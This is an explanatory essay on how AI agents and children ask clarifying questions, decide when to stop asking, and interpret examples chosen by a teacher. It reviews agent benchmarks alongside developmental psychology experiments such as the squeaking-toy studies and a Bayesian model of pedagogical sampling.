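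The training reward measures how much the question and its answer raised the model's probability for the user's true goal:

Reward = log P(goal | conversation, question, answer) − log P(goal | conversation)

Both terms are averages over the words of the goal, so long goals don't count for more. The model gets a reward of 0 if it asks nothing, and it can get a negative reward for a question that only adds distracting text. It therefore has an incentive to stay silent when it has no useful question. The simulated user revealed details only in reply to specific, relevant questions, because otherwise the model could have earned rewards with vague ones.

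With the trained model asking 1.2 questions per task, average success across five agents rose from 23.6% to 27.3%. A larger model without this training asked 2.6 questions per task in the same role and lowered success slightly, to 23.0%. In a separate test, success rose with the number of questions allowed, then levelled off or fell. Training also requires the user's true goal, which ordinary conversations rarely record.

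A gain of 3.7 points looks small, but more information could not have helped at least one of the agents much further. Qwen3-8B completed 15.4% of tasks when the request was vague and 17.8% with the trained questioner. When Deng and colleagues told it the user's full goal at the start, it still completed only 18%, so most of its failures had little to do with missing information.

### Requests in a person's own words

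In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested nine newer models on 74 web-browsing tasks. These involved either finding information on live websites or taking actions, such as ordering food, on copies of real ones. A model played 44 invented people, including domain experts, retirees, students and managers with deadlines. It rewrote each instruction as that person might have phrased it, then answered up to five questions from the model being tested.

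With the original instructions, the agents met an average of 68.9% of each task's requirements. With the rewritten ones, they met 44.1%, a relative drop of 36%. Every model did worse, with relative drops of between 28% and 45%. Among the rewritten instructions, experts' requests led to the best results (50.4%) and older people's to the worst (40.2%).

The fall exaggerates how badly the agents did, because the scoring used the original instruction even if the simulated user had asked for something else. In 11.2% of the runs that lost points, the user had asked to see a draft or review the work first, and the test counted it as a failure when the agent stopped as requested. In another 17.1%, the agent missed only requirements that the user had never mentioned, and a good clarifying question could most obviously have prevented these losses. In the largest group, 59.9%, the agent acted on what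 the user had said and still got something wrong.

Of the 609 questions the agents asked, only 24% were about something the user had left out, while 53% were about something the user had already said and the rest had nothing to do with any requirement. Users left out more on the information tasks, but only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked anything in more than 5% of those runs. They asked in about half of the action runs, where a mistake might send an email or place an order.

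Even when agents on information tasks asked about a missing requirement, they met it in only 10 of 33 cases (30%). They met the same requirements 61% of the time when they had the original instruction.

Li and colleagues then reran GPT-6 Astra with a rule that it must ask at least one question before acting. On the rewritten requests, its score went from 0.434 to 0.421, a difference that could easily be chance. The extra questions didn't draw out what was missing. On the information tasks, users mentioned 75.7% of the requirements without the rule and 74.0% with it.

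The simulated user also caused some failures. The original instructions for the action tasks were already complete, yet the rule lowered GPT-6 Astra's score on them from 0.583 to 0.472. Five tasks went from success to failure because the user's reply added a constraint that wasn't in the instruction, such as a year that didn't match the website's data. One task went from failure to success, so this result rests on very few cases. But such additions were common in the main experiment, where 78% of the simulated user's replies added details that weren't in the task, and 9% contradicted the task. Real people also think of new requirements when asked, but they usually want them met, whereas this test could penalize an agent for meeting them.

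Showing the agent the person's profile didn't recover the loss either. It lowered scores on information tasks by 0.027 and raised them on action tasks by 0.028, but only the drop was statistically significant. Li and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is carrying what the user said through a long series of actions.

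## Whom to ask, what to make of the answer and when to stop

Even a well-chosen question doesn't help if the person asked doesn't know the answer. The asker also has to judge whether the reply settled anything, then either act or ask again.

### Choosing somebody who knows

In a 2011 experiment by Mills and colleagues, children aged three to five questioned two puppets to find out which of several pictures was in a box. One puppet knew, and the other said it didn't know or, in a different version, gave wrong answers. About 60% of the children's questions went to the knowledgeable puppet, and the children chose better when the other one said it didn't know. This experiment and one from 2010 found that five-year-olds were better than three- and four-year-olds at choosing whom to ask and at asking enough questions.

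*Learning Who Knows What* (Mills and Landrum, 2016) describes those results and reports a similar game with 96 four-year-olds and 92 five-year-olds. Each box came with four pictures, such as a green apple, a green truck, a red apple and a red truck. Some children heard beforehand which puppet gave right answers, some watched both puppets answer sample questions, and some did both. The children asked the knowledgeable puppet about 70% of their questions, regardless of how they had learned about it, and around 90% of their questions were useful ones such as "What color is it?"

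Even so, the children identified an average of only 3.6 of the eight pictures, when guessing would have got them two. Many had stopped asking too soon. About half of the four-year-olds (52%) and 38% of the five-year-olds never asked enough questions to identify the picture in any of the eight boxes. Each box takes one question about colour and one about shape, so a child needs 16 questions for all eight. Four-year-olds asked an average of 11.4 questions and five-year-olds 13.3, and nearly a third of those went to the wrong puppet.

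### Choosing somebody clear

A person can know the answer and still explain it badly. In a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, *Children prefer to acquire information from unambiguous speakers*, Gillis (2011) tested whether children take this into account. Women on video gave clues about which of three pictures had a dot under it. If all three pictures were red, "It's under the red one" was no help, while "It's under the square one" gave the answer. After hearing two clues from each of two speakers, the child chose one of the speakers to help find a special sticker.

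In one study, 40 children aged four or five and 42 aged six or seven looked under a picture after each clue. In another, 19 younger and 22 older children only pointed, and never learned whether they were right. This is how often they chose the ambiguous speaker over the clear one:

| Age | Saw whether the clue worked | Never found out |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 | 36% | 51% |
| 6–7 | 21% | 36% |

The younger children avoided the ambiguous speaker only when they could see the results of her clues. They seem to have judged her by whether they found the dot. In the first study, children who didn't know where the dot was but happened to find it after both ambiguous clues showed no clear preference for the other speaker. In both studies, only the older children rated the ambiguous speakers as less helpful.

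Children who hadn't seen the dot's location also preferred an ambiguous speaker to one who was always wrong, choosing the ambiguous one 64% of the time. The wrong speaker would be more useful if the child could be sure she would be wrong again, because her clue would rule out one of the three pictures and the ambiguous clue would rule out none. But two wrong clues are weak evidence that the next will be wrong too.

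### Noticing that a reply isn't an answer

Frazier, Gelman and Wellman studied what happens after an adult replies to a child's question. The University of Hawaiʻi at Mānoa's *Professor co-authors child development study* (2009) describes two studies of children aged two to five. One used transcripts of six children's conversations over time. The other was a laboratory study of 42 children aged three to five, according to Live Science. Adults showed them puzzling things, such as a box of all-red crayons or a story about a boy who pours orange juice on his cereal. When a child asked why the boy did that, the adult either explained ("He thought it was milk in the pitcher") or made a remark about liking milk on cereal.

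New America reports that children were significantly more likely to agree or ask a follow-up question after an explanation. Ruggeri, Lombrozo and colleagues (2016) note in *Sources of Developmental Change in the Efficiency of Information Search* that children tended to repeat the original question or suggest their own explanation after a reply that explained nothing.

As in *Children's questions*, attention alone didn't satisfy the children. To react differently to the remark about milk, a child has to remember the question and notice that the reply doesn't answer it. An adult could make that remark whether the boy had made a mistake, was being silly or loved orange juice, so it gives the child no reason to favour one explanation over the others.

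Someone who repeats a question after a non-answer shows this kind of tracking, but someone who repeats it after a clear answer has lost track. Rephrasing can be more useful than repeating, because the adult may have misunderstood the original wording.

### Asking when only one possibility is left

Ruggeri and colleagues found that older children often make the opposite mistake to Mills and Landrum's preschoolers and ask too many questions. Their version of twenty questions had 16 objects in nested groups. Players might have to find out, for example, which kind of thing lived on an imaginary planet called Apres. The objects were animals and plants. The eight animals were four fish and four birds, and the birds were two owls and two parrots. The answer could be a group of any size, so there were 14 possibilities: two large groups, four medium ones and eight small ones.

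The experimenter answered "yes", "no" or "some". If only parrots lived on Apres, the answer to a question about birds was "some". With three possible answers, a question can yield more than one bit of information. A first question about all the animals yields 1.29 bits, one about birds 1.16 and one about parrots 0.75. Adults first asked about one of the two largest groups in 62% of rounds, ten-year-olds in 38% and seven-year-olds in 14%.

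The 24 seven-year-olds, 23 ten-year-olds and 23 university students each played three rounds:

| | Questions per round | Questions after one possibility was left | Did this in at least one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-year-olds | 4.92 | 1.28 | 83% |
| Ten-year-olds | 4.38 | 0.81 | 70% |
| Adults | 3.36 | 0.32 | 52% |

A player who always asked the most informative question would have needed 2.85 questions on average. Unnecessary questions account for about three-fifths of the gap between the seven-year-olds and the adults.

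These questions gain exactly 0 bits. Suppose a child has heard "some" for animals, "some" for birds and "no" for owls. Only parrots fit, so their probability is 1 and "Are there parrots?" can only get a yes. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so there is no uncertainty left for that answer to reduce.

A second experiment, with 67 new participants, checked whether the age gap came from difficulty thinking of questions about groups. Everyone had to test one object at a time, which should have narrowed the gap if that difficulty were the cause, but the gap grew. Seven-year-olds tested an average of 7.79 objects, ten-year-olds 5.96 and adults 4.11. Again, most children kept testing after the answer was settled, as did 48% of adults.

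Ruggeri and colleagues conclude that children have a different stopping rule, a rule for deciding that no more questions are needed. One child who had probably worked out the answer wanted to "ask just one more question, to be sure". Most of the children's unnecessary questions got a "no", so they weren't simply hoping to hear "yes". They may have been considering combinations that the researchers left out, such as desks and high chairs together, but nobody offered one as an answer.

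Children who stop too early and children who stop too late could both be losing track of what is still possible. Age alone doesn't determine which mistake a child makes, because the four- to six-year-olds who searched for animals and plants by pointing at pictures also carried on too long. Mills and Landrum's preschoolers also had to work out which puppet to believe.

### When it makes sense to ask again

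When only one possibility remains, asking about it is still useful if an earlier answer might be false. Children seem to have some sense of this. In Mills and Landrum's game, 50% of the children who had only watched the puppets double-checked an answer at least once, compared with 33% of those who had only heard which puppet to trust. Children who double-checked also identified more pictures, 4.1 out of eight compared with 3.3, although they may just have been more careful in general.

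An agent can calculate whether to double-check. Suppose the agent with the reports folder thinks that deleting and archiving are equally likely, and that one reply in ten is wrong because the user misread the question. The user replies "delete", so the agent is 90% sure that the user wants to delete. Asking again would gain 0.21 bits of information.

As before, suppose that wrongly deleting the reports wastes ten hours and wrongly archiving them wastes ten minutes. After one reply of "delete", the agent is 90% sure the user wants them deleted, but it should archive them, because the expected loss is 0.9 × 10 = 9 minutes for archiving and 0.1 × 600 = 60 minutes for deleting. If the user says "delete" a second time, the agent is 99% sure and can delete them. If the replies conflict, it should archive them. Averaged over both outcomes, a second question reduces the expected loss from 9 minutes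 to 6.9, so it is worth asking if it takes the user less than about two minutes.

Now suppose the choice is between sorting by year and sorting by client, and either mistake would take 60 minutes to fix. The second question still gains 0.21 bits, but it doesn't reduce the expected time spent fixing a mistake. After one reply, that time is 6 minutes. Two matching replies bring it below one minute, but two conflicting replies raise it to 30, and the average is still 6.

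These calculations hold only if a mistake in the first reply doesn't make a mistake in the second more likely. A user who misread "remove" once will probably misread it again, so an agent that double-checks should change the wording, for example by asking "Will anybody need these files again?"

### What users are able to answer

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, studied which missing information matters most to an agent that fixes software bugs, and whether the person who reported the bug could supply it. They had a model rewrite 500 bug reports with some information removed. On a sample of 700 rewritten reports, the agent's success rate was 23.7%, compared with 43.8% when it had the full reports.

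Error messages and other details of the failure had the strongest link to success, ahead of guidance on how to make the fix. Descriptions of what the software should have done mattered less. The margins of error overlap, so this ranking is tentative.

The researchers counted a question as answerable if the full report contained the answer and the shortened one didn't. By this measure, only about 37% of GPT-5's questions were answerable, though real users may know things that they didn't put in the report. Answerable questions tended to be about something the user could look at, copy or run. Most users can answer "Which Python version?", but they may not be able to answer "What is the middleware execution order?" because they may never have seen the inner workings of the program.

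On 250 of the shortened reports, a model asked its questions before the agent started work, and the agent got answers drawn from the full report:

| Who asked | Questions per report | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 5.2 | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| CLARITI | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full report | 0 | 41.6% |

Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained a small model, CLARITI, to ask relevant, answerable questions. It led GPT-5 by three bugs, so the two did about equally well, but CLARITI asked 41% fewer questions. Of its questions, 26% were about details of the failure, compared with 10% of GPT-5's. On one bug report, GPT-5 asked only unanswerable questions, while CLARITI asked no questions.

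When the researchers left out the reward for answerable questions, success fell to 24.4%, hardly better than when the agent asked nothing. They attribute this to unanswerable questions cluttering the information the agent works from. That may be part of the reason, but the share of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34%, which seems too small a change to explain the whole drop.

### Vague, contradictory and final answers

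Users don't always answer clarifying questions helpfully. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 6,120 short conversations with six types of simulated user. At each turn, the model had to choose whether to ask another question or answer the original request.

Their stopping rule treats each detail the model might need, such as a budget or a date, as a slot that can be unfilled, filled or in conflict. The model should stop asking once every required slot is filled and no conflicts remain. These are the percentages of correct choices for three of the models:

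| The user's reply | Correct choice | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4.1 | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | Answer | 36.8 | 69.2 | 96.6 |
| Refuses to clarify | Answer | 35.6 | 40.7 | 72.9 |
| Partial or vague | Ask | 94.8 | 81.9 | 36.5 |
| Off the subject | Ask | 96.1 | 89.1 | 60.3 |
| Contradictory | Ask | 91.9 | 82.0 | 42.4 |
| Factually wrong | Ask | 93.7 | 69.9 | 38.8 |

Luo and colleagues conclude that models tend to answer too soon. Qwen-2.5-7B did, usually accepting a vague reply and going ahead. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked another question after 63% of precise replies, much as the seven-year-olds did when they already had enough information. All ten models are now old, so current ones may do better.

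The test probably exaggerates how often models ask too many questions. Luo and colleagues didn't record which details each request required. They based the correct choice mainly on the type of user, so a model lost marks for asking a sensible second question after a precise reply. For example, a user who wants help with a report may name the subject but not the length.

They also report that models get worse as a conversation goes on. GPT-4.1's score, for instance, fell from 77.7% on the first turn to 56.9% on the second. Much of this decline may come from the scoring. For all ten models, multiplying the first-turn score by the model's average across the six types of user gives the second-turn score to within one percentage point. That would happen if a model got credit for the second turn only when it had also been right on the first.

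Keeping an explicit record of the slots seems to help. Luo and colleagues' ClarifyAgent system picks out what the user has said, guesses the type of user, updates the slots and then decides whether to ask. It raised Qwen-2.5-7B's average from 57.9% to 88.0%, or to 81.5% without the guess about the user. However, it chose from the same six user types that the researchers had used to create the conversations, and real users won't all fit those types.

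### Working rules for an agent

An agent should ask a person questions that person can answer. The owner of the reports folder can say whether anybody still needs the 2019 reports, but may not know which spreadsheets link to them. The agent can find the links itself or ask the colleague who maintains the spreadsheets.

The agent should then check whether the reply answers its question. If the user says "just tidy it", the agent still doesn't know whether it may delete anything. It can try once more with a narrower question, such as "Is there anything here you want me to delete?" If the user refuses to say more, the agent should stop asking and choose an action that is easy to undo, because a refusal to clarify isn't permission to delete the files.

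An agent should stop asking when no remaining interpretation would change what it does. It doesn't need to know whether the user is making room for new reports or preparing for an audit if it would move the same files to the same archive either way. When replies may be wrong, the agent also has to consider interpretations that the user seems to have ruled out, so it may be right to double-check before deleting files but not before sorting them.

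## How children learn from examples chosen by a teacher

People often explain what they mean by showing examples, and what a child can learn from an example depends on how it came up. A child who hears "dog" because a dog has walked past learns one thing the word applies to. When a parent teaches the word by pointing to a dog in a picture book, the parent has picked that dog over everything else in the book, so the child can also learn from what the parent passed over.

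*A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014) distinguishes three ways of choosing an example. Suppose a speaker in a room full of objects is showing a learner what "cat" means. Under weak sampling, the speaker picks any object at random and says whether it is a cat. The object will often be something like a desk, and knowing that a desk is not a cat leaves a vast number of possible meanings. Under strong sampling, the speaker picks at random from only the things the word covers. This tells the learner more, because the speaker is more likely to pick a cat if the word covers only cats than if it covers all the furniture and animals in the room. Under pedagogical sampling, the speaker considers which wrong ideas the learner might have and picks examples that rule them out.

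A literal reader takes every example as plain evidence, however it came up. A pedagogical reader also asks why the teacher chose it.

### The teacher's equation and the learner's

The model has one equation for each person. With *h* for the idea being taught and *d* for the examples, the teacher's equation is:

Teacher(*d* | *h*) ∝ Learner(*h* | *d*)^*α*

The left side is the probability that the teacher will choose these examples if *h* is true. It is proportional (∝) to how strongly the learner would believe *h* after seeing them, raised to the power *α*. The exponent *α* sets how strongly the teacher favors helpful examples. At 0, the teacher picks at random among examples that fit *h*, and at very high values always picks the most helpful ones. Shafto and colleagues set *α* to 1, so the teacher is twice as likely to choose an example that would leave the learner twice as confident of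 the truth.

The learner applies Bayes' rule, using the teacher's choice as the probability of the evidence:

Learner(*h* | *d*) = Teacher(*d* | *h*) × P(*h*) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all the possible ideas)

Each equation depends on the result of the other. One way to solve them is to start with a teacher who chooses examples at random, work out what the learner would conclude, then work out what a helpful teacher would choose for that learner, and repeat until the numbers stop changing. The model describes the conclusions that good reasoning should reach. Shafto and colleagues don't claim that people go through these rounds in their heads, and people may reach the same conclusions in some simpler way.

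### A toy with one function or two

Suppose a toy either squeaks and does nothing else, or squeaks and also lights up, and a child thinks the two are equally likely. The child then sees the toy squeak. If an accident set off one of its functions at random, a toy that only squeaks was certain to squeak, while a toy with two functions had a 50% chance of squeaking rather than lighting up:

Belief in "only squeaks" = (1 × 0.5) ÷ (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.67

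Now suppose that a helpful expert demonstrated the squeak and stopped there. If the toy had two functions, such an expert would show the squeak alone only 5% of the time:

Belief in "only squeaks" = (1 × 0.5) ÷ (1 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5) = 0.95

The child has seen the same squeak in both cases. The rest of the difference comes from what the expert could have shown but didn't.

The 5% isn't arbitrary, because the two equations can produce it. Start with a teacher who, given a toy with two functions, tosses a coin between showing the squeak alone and showing both. Each round of reasoning makes the teacher less willing to leave out the light:

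| Rounds of reasoning | Chance that the teacher of a two-function toy shows only the squeak | Learner's belief in "only squeaks" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.67 |
| 1 | 25% | 0.80 |
| 2 | 17% | 0.86 |
| 9 | 5% | 0.95 |

With endless rounds the learner would become certain, which would be a mistake, since real teachers forget things and run out of time.

After an accident, how strongly the child believes in "only squeaks" depends on what the accident could have set off. If somebody knocks one particular tube and it squeaks, the child learns nothing about the parts nobody touched, and the belief stays at 0.5. It rises to 0.67 only if the accident could just as easily have set off the light.

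Adults behave much as the model predicts. Shafto and colleagues had 73 American students play a game in which a teacher marks points on a board as inside or outside a hidden rectangle. A teacher with two inside points to place does best to put them in opposite corners, and a learner who expects this can draw the smallest rectangle that holds both. Eighteen of the students played the teacher. After adjusting for area, 87% of their inside points were in the corners, and 97% of their outside points were in the nearest of three bands around the rectangle.

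When students believed that a teacher had chosen the points, they tended to draw rectangles with the inside points in the corners. Those who had picked the points themselves did not. (There was no real teacher, and the computer supplied the points.)

### Preschoolers and the squeaking toy

Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011), in *The double-edged sword of pedagogy*, tested the model's main prediction on 85 children aged four to six at a science museum. They built a toy out of coloured pipes that did four things. It squeaked when a child pulled out a yellow tube, a hidden button lit up a blue tube, a small pad played notes, and two black tubes contained mirrors that showed the child's face without reversing it.

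Twenty-five children got a lesson. The experimenter said "I'm going to show you how my toy works" and made it squeak twice. Another 20 got the same lesson, but the experimenter then broke off and said she had to go and write something down. With a third group, she said she had just found the toy, and made it squeak as if by accident before doing it again. A fourth group saw the toy but no squeak. She then invited all the children to figure out how the toy worked, and left them to play. These are the averages:

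| What the child saw | Time playing | Different actions tried | Share of playtime on the squeaking tube | Other functions found, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesson | 119 seconds | 4.0 | 68% | 0.72 |
| Interrupted lesson | 180 seconds | 5.3 | 53% | 1.30 |
| Accident | 133 seconds | 5.9 | 38% | 1.20 |
| No squeak | 206 seconds | 6.2 | – | 1.15 |

The children who got the full lesson found about 40% fewer of the other functions than the children who didn't. They also played for less time, but that doesn't explain the difference, because they tried fewer things even in the first minute.

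The interrupted lesson is the most useful comparison because those children heard the same words and saw the same demonstration as the full-lesson group, but had a reason to think the experimenter might have had more to show. However, the statistical tests compared the full-lesson group with all the other groups combined, not with the interrupted group alone. On some measures, one of those other groups was close to the full-lesson group. For example, children in the accident group played for only 14 seconds longer than those in the full-lesson group.

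A second experiment, with 64 children, tested whether children have to be taught directly for a lesson to affect them. The experimenter taught some of them directly. The others sat about two metres away while she taught another child, taught their own parent, or played with the toy alone and said that she liked to make it squeak.

| What the child saw | Different actions tried | Share of playtime on the squeaking tube | Other functions found, out of 3 |
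|---|---|---|---|
| A lesson for themselves | 3.1 | 52% | 0.50 |
| A lesson for another child | 3.9 | 60% | 0.75 |
| A lesson for their parent | 5.3 | 37% | 1.31 |
| The experimenter playing alone | 5.1 | 36% | 1.00 |

Overhearing another child's lesson had much the same effect on children as being taught directly. The model predicts this, because a good teacher picks examples to suit what the pupil already knows. Another child probably knows about as much as the listener, so a lesson that is complete for one should be complete for the other. A lesson for an adult, however, may leave out things that adults already know or don't care about.

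Bonawitz and colleagues can't fully rule out the alternative explanation that the children paid less attention when the pupil was their own parent, but the children learned to work the squeaker equally well in both cases. Total playing time didn't differ significantly between the groups in this experiment, so the evidence that a lesson narrows children's play is stronger than the evidence that it shortens their play.

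### Faster learning and less discovery

A child who trusts a teacher to be thorough can learn what a toy does without testing every part of it. In the worked example, one demonstration by an expert took the child from complete uncertainty to 95% confidence, which was justified if the expert was thorough. The inference misleads the child when the teacher leaves something out, because the child then has little reason to look for it.

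The experiments measured only the harm from teaching. The experimenter knew about all four functions and deliberately showed one, so a child who sensibly concluded that there was only one was bound to be wrong. If she had shown all four, the children would have learned them in a minute or two and had little left to find. The children who got the lesson spent more of their time on the squeaker, but nobody tested whether they learned to use it faster.

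In the previous experiments on stopping, seven-year-olds kept asking questions after the answer was settled. Here, younger children stopped exploring a toy with most of it still unexamined. Their behavior was more understandable, because an adult who seemed to know the toy had told them how it worked.

Whether a lesson's benefits outweigh its drawbacks depends on how much the teacher knows and how likely the child is to discover things alone. Laura Schulz, one of the researchers, says in MIT News' *Don't show, don't tell?* that it would make no sense to learn reading, calculus or driving by exploration. For other subjects, she suggests that teachers say outright that there may be more to find. Bonawitz and colleagues add that a teacher can let children explore first and teach afterwards. They also point out that even an expert can't know what a curious child might discover that nobody has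 noticed yet.

### The same examples, picked by someone else

In 2007, Fei Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum ran a word-learning experiment that varied who picked the examples but kept the examples the same. Lewis and Frank describe it in *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning* and report five attempts to repeat it. Learners heard a made-up word for three objects of the same narrow kind, much as three Dalmatians are one kind of dog. In one version, a teacher who knew the word picked all three. In the other, the teacher named one object, and the learner picked two more and heard that they were right. The experimenter then asked which other objects the word applied to.

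Learners gave the word a narrower meaning when the teacher chose the examples. The display from Lewis and Frank's own first experiment shows why this makes sense. It had 15 objects of the same shape, divided into three kinds of five that differed in colour and pattern. Suppose the first example is red, and the word is equally likely to mean the red kind or any object of that shape. If it meant any object of that shape, a teacher who picked two more at random would pick two red ones only 6.6% of the time (4/14 × 3/13). If it meant the red kind, the teacher would always pick two red ones. A learner who sees three red examples should therefore raise the probability of the narrow meaning from 0.5 to 0.94. A teacher trying to help would be even less likely to pick three red objects for a word that covered every colour.

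If the learner picks the two red objects, their matching color doesn't depend on what the word means. The learner would hear "correct" under either meaning, so belief in the narrow meaning stays at 0.5.

Xu and Tenenbaum's experiment was small, with 24 children and 14 adults, but it produced a very large effect. Lewis and Frank measure the effect with Cohen's *d*, on which 0.5 counts as medium. The original results were 1.21 for children and 1.49 for adults, but the margins of error were so wide that the true figure for adults could have been anything from 0.01 to 2.97.

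Lewis and Frank recruited 1,185 adults, four groups online and one in person, and kept 803 in the analysis. All five experiments found effects in the same direction as the original, but only two were statistically significant. Combining the five results with the original ones gives an effect of 0.53, about a third of the original size for adults. So who picks the examples probably matters to adults, though less than it first seemed. None of the five groups included children, so the evidence for children in this task still comes from the 24 in the original study.

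Other psychologists doubt that children are reasoning about probability in such tasks. Their experiments concern a related finding of Xu and Tenenbaum's, that people read a word more narrowly after three similar examples than after one. Lewis and Frank report that Spencer, Perone and colleagues (2011) found this effect when people saw the three examples together but not when they saw them one after another. This difference in timing shouldn't matter to somebody weighing up a coincidence, unless they have forgotten the earlier examples. Spencer and colleagues prefer an explanation based on memory and attention.

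Jenkins and colleagues (2015) tested a prediction of Xu and Tenenbaum's model, that children who know more about a category should interpret the word more narrowly. Those children interpreted it more broadly than both less knowledgeable children and adults. The model couldn't reproduce this result even when the researchers gave it the children's own judgements of which objects were similar.

### Teachers who leave things out

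A child who assumes that teachers are thorough needs a way to notice when one isn't. Hyowon Gweon, Hannah Pelton and two others tested this in 2014, in an experiment described in *Order Matters* (Gweon and Asaba, 2018). Six- and seven-year-olds watched a puppet teach another puppet about a toy by showing one thing it did. For some of the children, that was all the toy did, while the others knew that it did three more things.

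The teacher gave every child the same lesson, showing one function of a toy, but children rated the teacher as less helpful if the toy had other functions. The same teacher then brought out a new toy and again showed one function. Children who had seen the teacher leave out functions of the first toy explored the new one more broadly than those who had seen a complete lesson.

In the worked case, these children had raised their estimate of how often this teacher would show only part of a toy. If they now thought it happened half the time instead of 5% of the time, a demonstration of one function would raise their belief in "only one" to 0.67 instead of 0.95, and the new toy would be worth exploring. Children who restrict their play after a lesson might have concluded that the toy does nothing else, or only that this is the proper way to play with it. The result favors the first explanation,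 because the second gives children no obvious reason to rate a teacher lower for leaving out functions.

Children can draw conclusions from a lesson before they are old enough to judge it. Gweon and Asaba showed children a complete lesson and an incomplete one, and had them rate each teacher on a scale of faces from frowning to smiling. Six- and seven-year-olds rated the teacher of the incomplete lesson lower, whichever lesson they saw first. Four- and five-year-olds did so only if they had seen the complete lesson first. Four-year-olds who were asked to choose between the two teachers after watching both preferred the one who had shown everything.

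Gweon and Asaba think young children have trouble coming up with the better lesson the teacher could have given. The same thing happens with language. Four-year-olds accept "the cat and the cow are sleeping" as a description of a picture in which a dog is asleep too, but they reject "only the cat and the cow are sleeping". Similarly, five-year-olds could recognise a good question before they could invent one.

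Four-year-olds already assume that a lesson is complete, so an incomplete one can mislead them. They may not recognize that a lesson is incomplete, even when they know what the teacher left out, unless they can compare it with a better one.

### Are infants prepared for teaching?

In Bonawitz and colleagues' account, children infer from what a teacher knows and intends that a lesson is complete. Gergely Csibra and György Gergely's theory of natural pedagogy, proposed in 2009, starts instead with infants' sensitivity to ostensive signals, which show that someone is addressing them and has something to teach. *Meaning as mentalization* lists three that may be innate: eye contact, the tone of voice adults use with babies, and responding to the infant in turn. According to the theory, an infant who notices such a signal expects to learn something general about a kind of object and needn't work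 out what the adult is thinking.

Early experiments supported the theory. Senju and Csibra found in 2008 that six-month-olds followed an adult's gaze to an object only if the adult had first looked at them or greeted them. In another study from that year, described by Shafto and colleagues, an experimenter repeatedly hid a toy in one location and then, in full view, hid it in another. Ten-month-olds often keep searching the first location, but they did so much less when the experimenter hadn't made eye contact or called their name. This suggests that infants who received these cues took the earlier hiding as a lesson about where the toy belongs.

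The rival explanation is that these signals only get an infant's attention. Szufnarowska, Rohlfing and colleagues (2014), in *Is ostension any more than attention?*, showed 22 six-month-olds videos of a woman who turned to look at one of two toys. Before turning, she looked at the infant, nodded, shivered with her eyes down, or only looked down. Infants followed her gaze after eye contact and also after the shivering, which isn't a sign that she was addressing them. When she had only looked down, they didn't follow her gaze and had spent less time looking at her head.

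Szufnarowska and colleagues conclude that a central claim of natural pedagogy is false. Their result counts against the claim that infants follow gaze only after an ostensive signal, and *Gaze Following Is Not Dependent on Ostensive Cues* (2018) reached the same conclusion. But the experiment didn't test what the infants learned about the toys, and following someone's gaze isn't the same as learning from it.

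In a 2008 study by Yoon, Johnson and Csibra, nine-month-olds seemed to remember what an object looked like after an actress had greeted them and pointed at it, but where it was after she had ignored them and reached for it. Silverstein, Gliga and colleagues, in *Probing communication-induced memory biases in preverbal infants*, tried twice to replicate this result, with plans registered in advance, and failed both times. In their first attempt, 6 of the 24 infants showed the original pattern and 4 showed the reverse. For the second, they changed their method on Csibra's advice. Their statistical analysis moderately favoured there being no effect. They also describe a 2016 study with a live adult that partly replicated the original result. Eye contact made infants remember the object's appearance at the expense of its location, but without eye contact they remembered both.

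Few researchers have compared eye contact directly with other ways of getting an infant's attention, and the review *Do the Eyes Have It?* describes the results as inconsistent overall. The attention account is harder to reconcile with findings from older children. Preschoolers explored more after the interrupted lesson than after the full one, even though they got the same eye contact and heard the same words. Those who overheard another child's lesson explored less, although nobody was addressing them. By that age, ostensive signals are neither enough nor necessary to limit exploration. Bonawitz and colleagues don't take this as a refutation of natural pedagogy, which is a theory about infants. Children might start by responding to the signals and later learn when they can trust a lesson to be complete.

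### Children who get few lessons

American children get a lot of direct teaching, so they could have learned from experience that lessons tend to be complete. In *Learning From Others and Spontaneous Exploration*, Shneidman, Gweon and colleagues (2016) looked for the effect in children with less of this experience. They first repeated the museum experiment with 77 American two-year-olds and a simpler felt toy. The children spent 66% of their playtime on the beeper after a lesson about it, compared with 48% after an interrupted lesson and 47% after an accident.

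They then compared 30 American children with 36 from Yucatec Mayan villages in Mexico, where adults expect small children to learn mainly by watching. All were between two and three and a half years old. An experimenter either showed the child what the toy did or pressed the beeper while talking on the phone and ignoring the child. In both places, children tried fewer actions after the lesson. The Mayan children averaged 4.2 actions after a lesson and 5.4 after the phone call, while the American children averaged 2.9 and 5.5.

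Experience may still play a part. Among the Mayan children who got the lesson, the younger half spent 49% of their playtime on the beeper and the older half 85%, while age made no difference among the Americans. Mayan adults talk to children more as the children get older, which could explain the difference, but only 17 Mayan children got the lesson. Shneidman and colleagues also couldn't tell whether two-year-olds thought that the toy did nothing else or that they weren't supposed to do anything else with it.

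A study of imitation gives less support to natural pedagogy. Shneidman, Gaskins and Woodward (2016), in *Child-directed teaching and social learning at 18 months of age*, taught infants to use new objects on one day and let them watch somebody use different ones on another. Mayan infants copied what they had watched as readily as what they had been taught. So did American infants, although those taught on their first visit copied more overall. The researchers conclude that direct teaching may have no automatic or universal value for infants.

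These findings are compatible with the results from the felt toy, because one study measured whether infants copied what an adult had done and the other measured how much children explored beyond it. A child could copy a lesson and an overheard action equally well and still treat only the lesson as complete.

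## How AI systems should read a user's examples

Suppose the reports folder holds ten reports, five from 2023 and five from 2024, with the oldest at the top of the list. The user drags two of the 2023 reports into an archive, tells the agent "like this" and leaves for a meeting. The agent estimates that the user is equally likely to want all ten archived or only the five from 2023.

A literal reader learns nothing about the 2024 reports from these examples. The two files belong in the archive under either interpretation, so the reader still gives "only 2023" a probability of 0.5.

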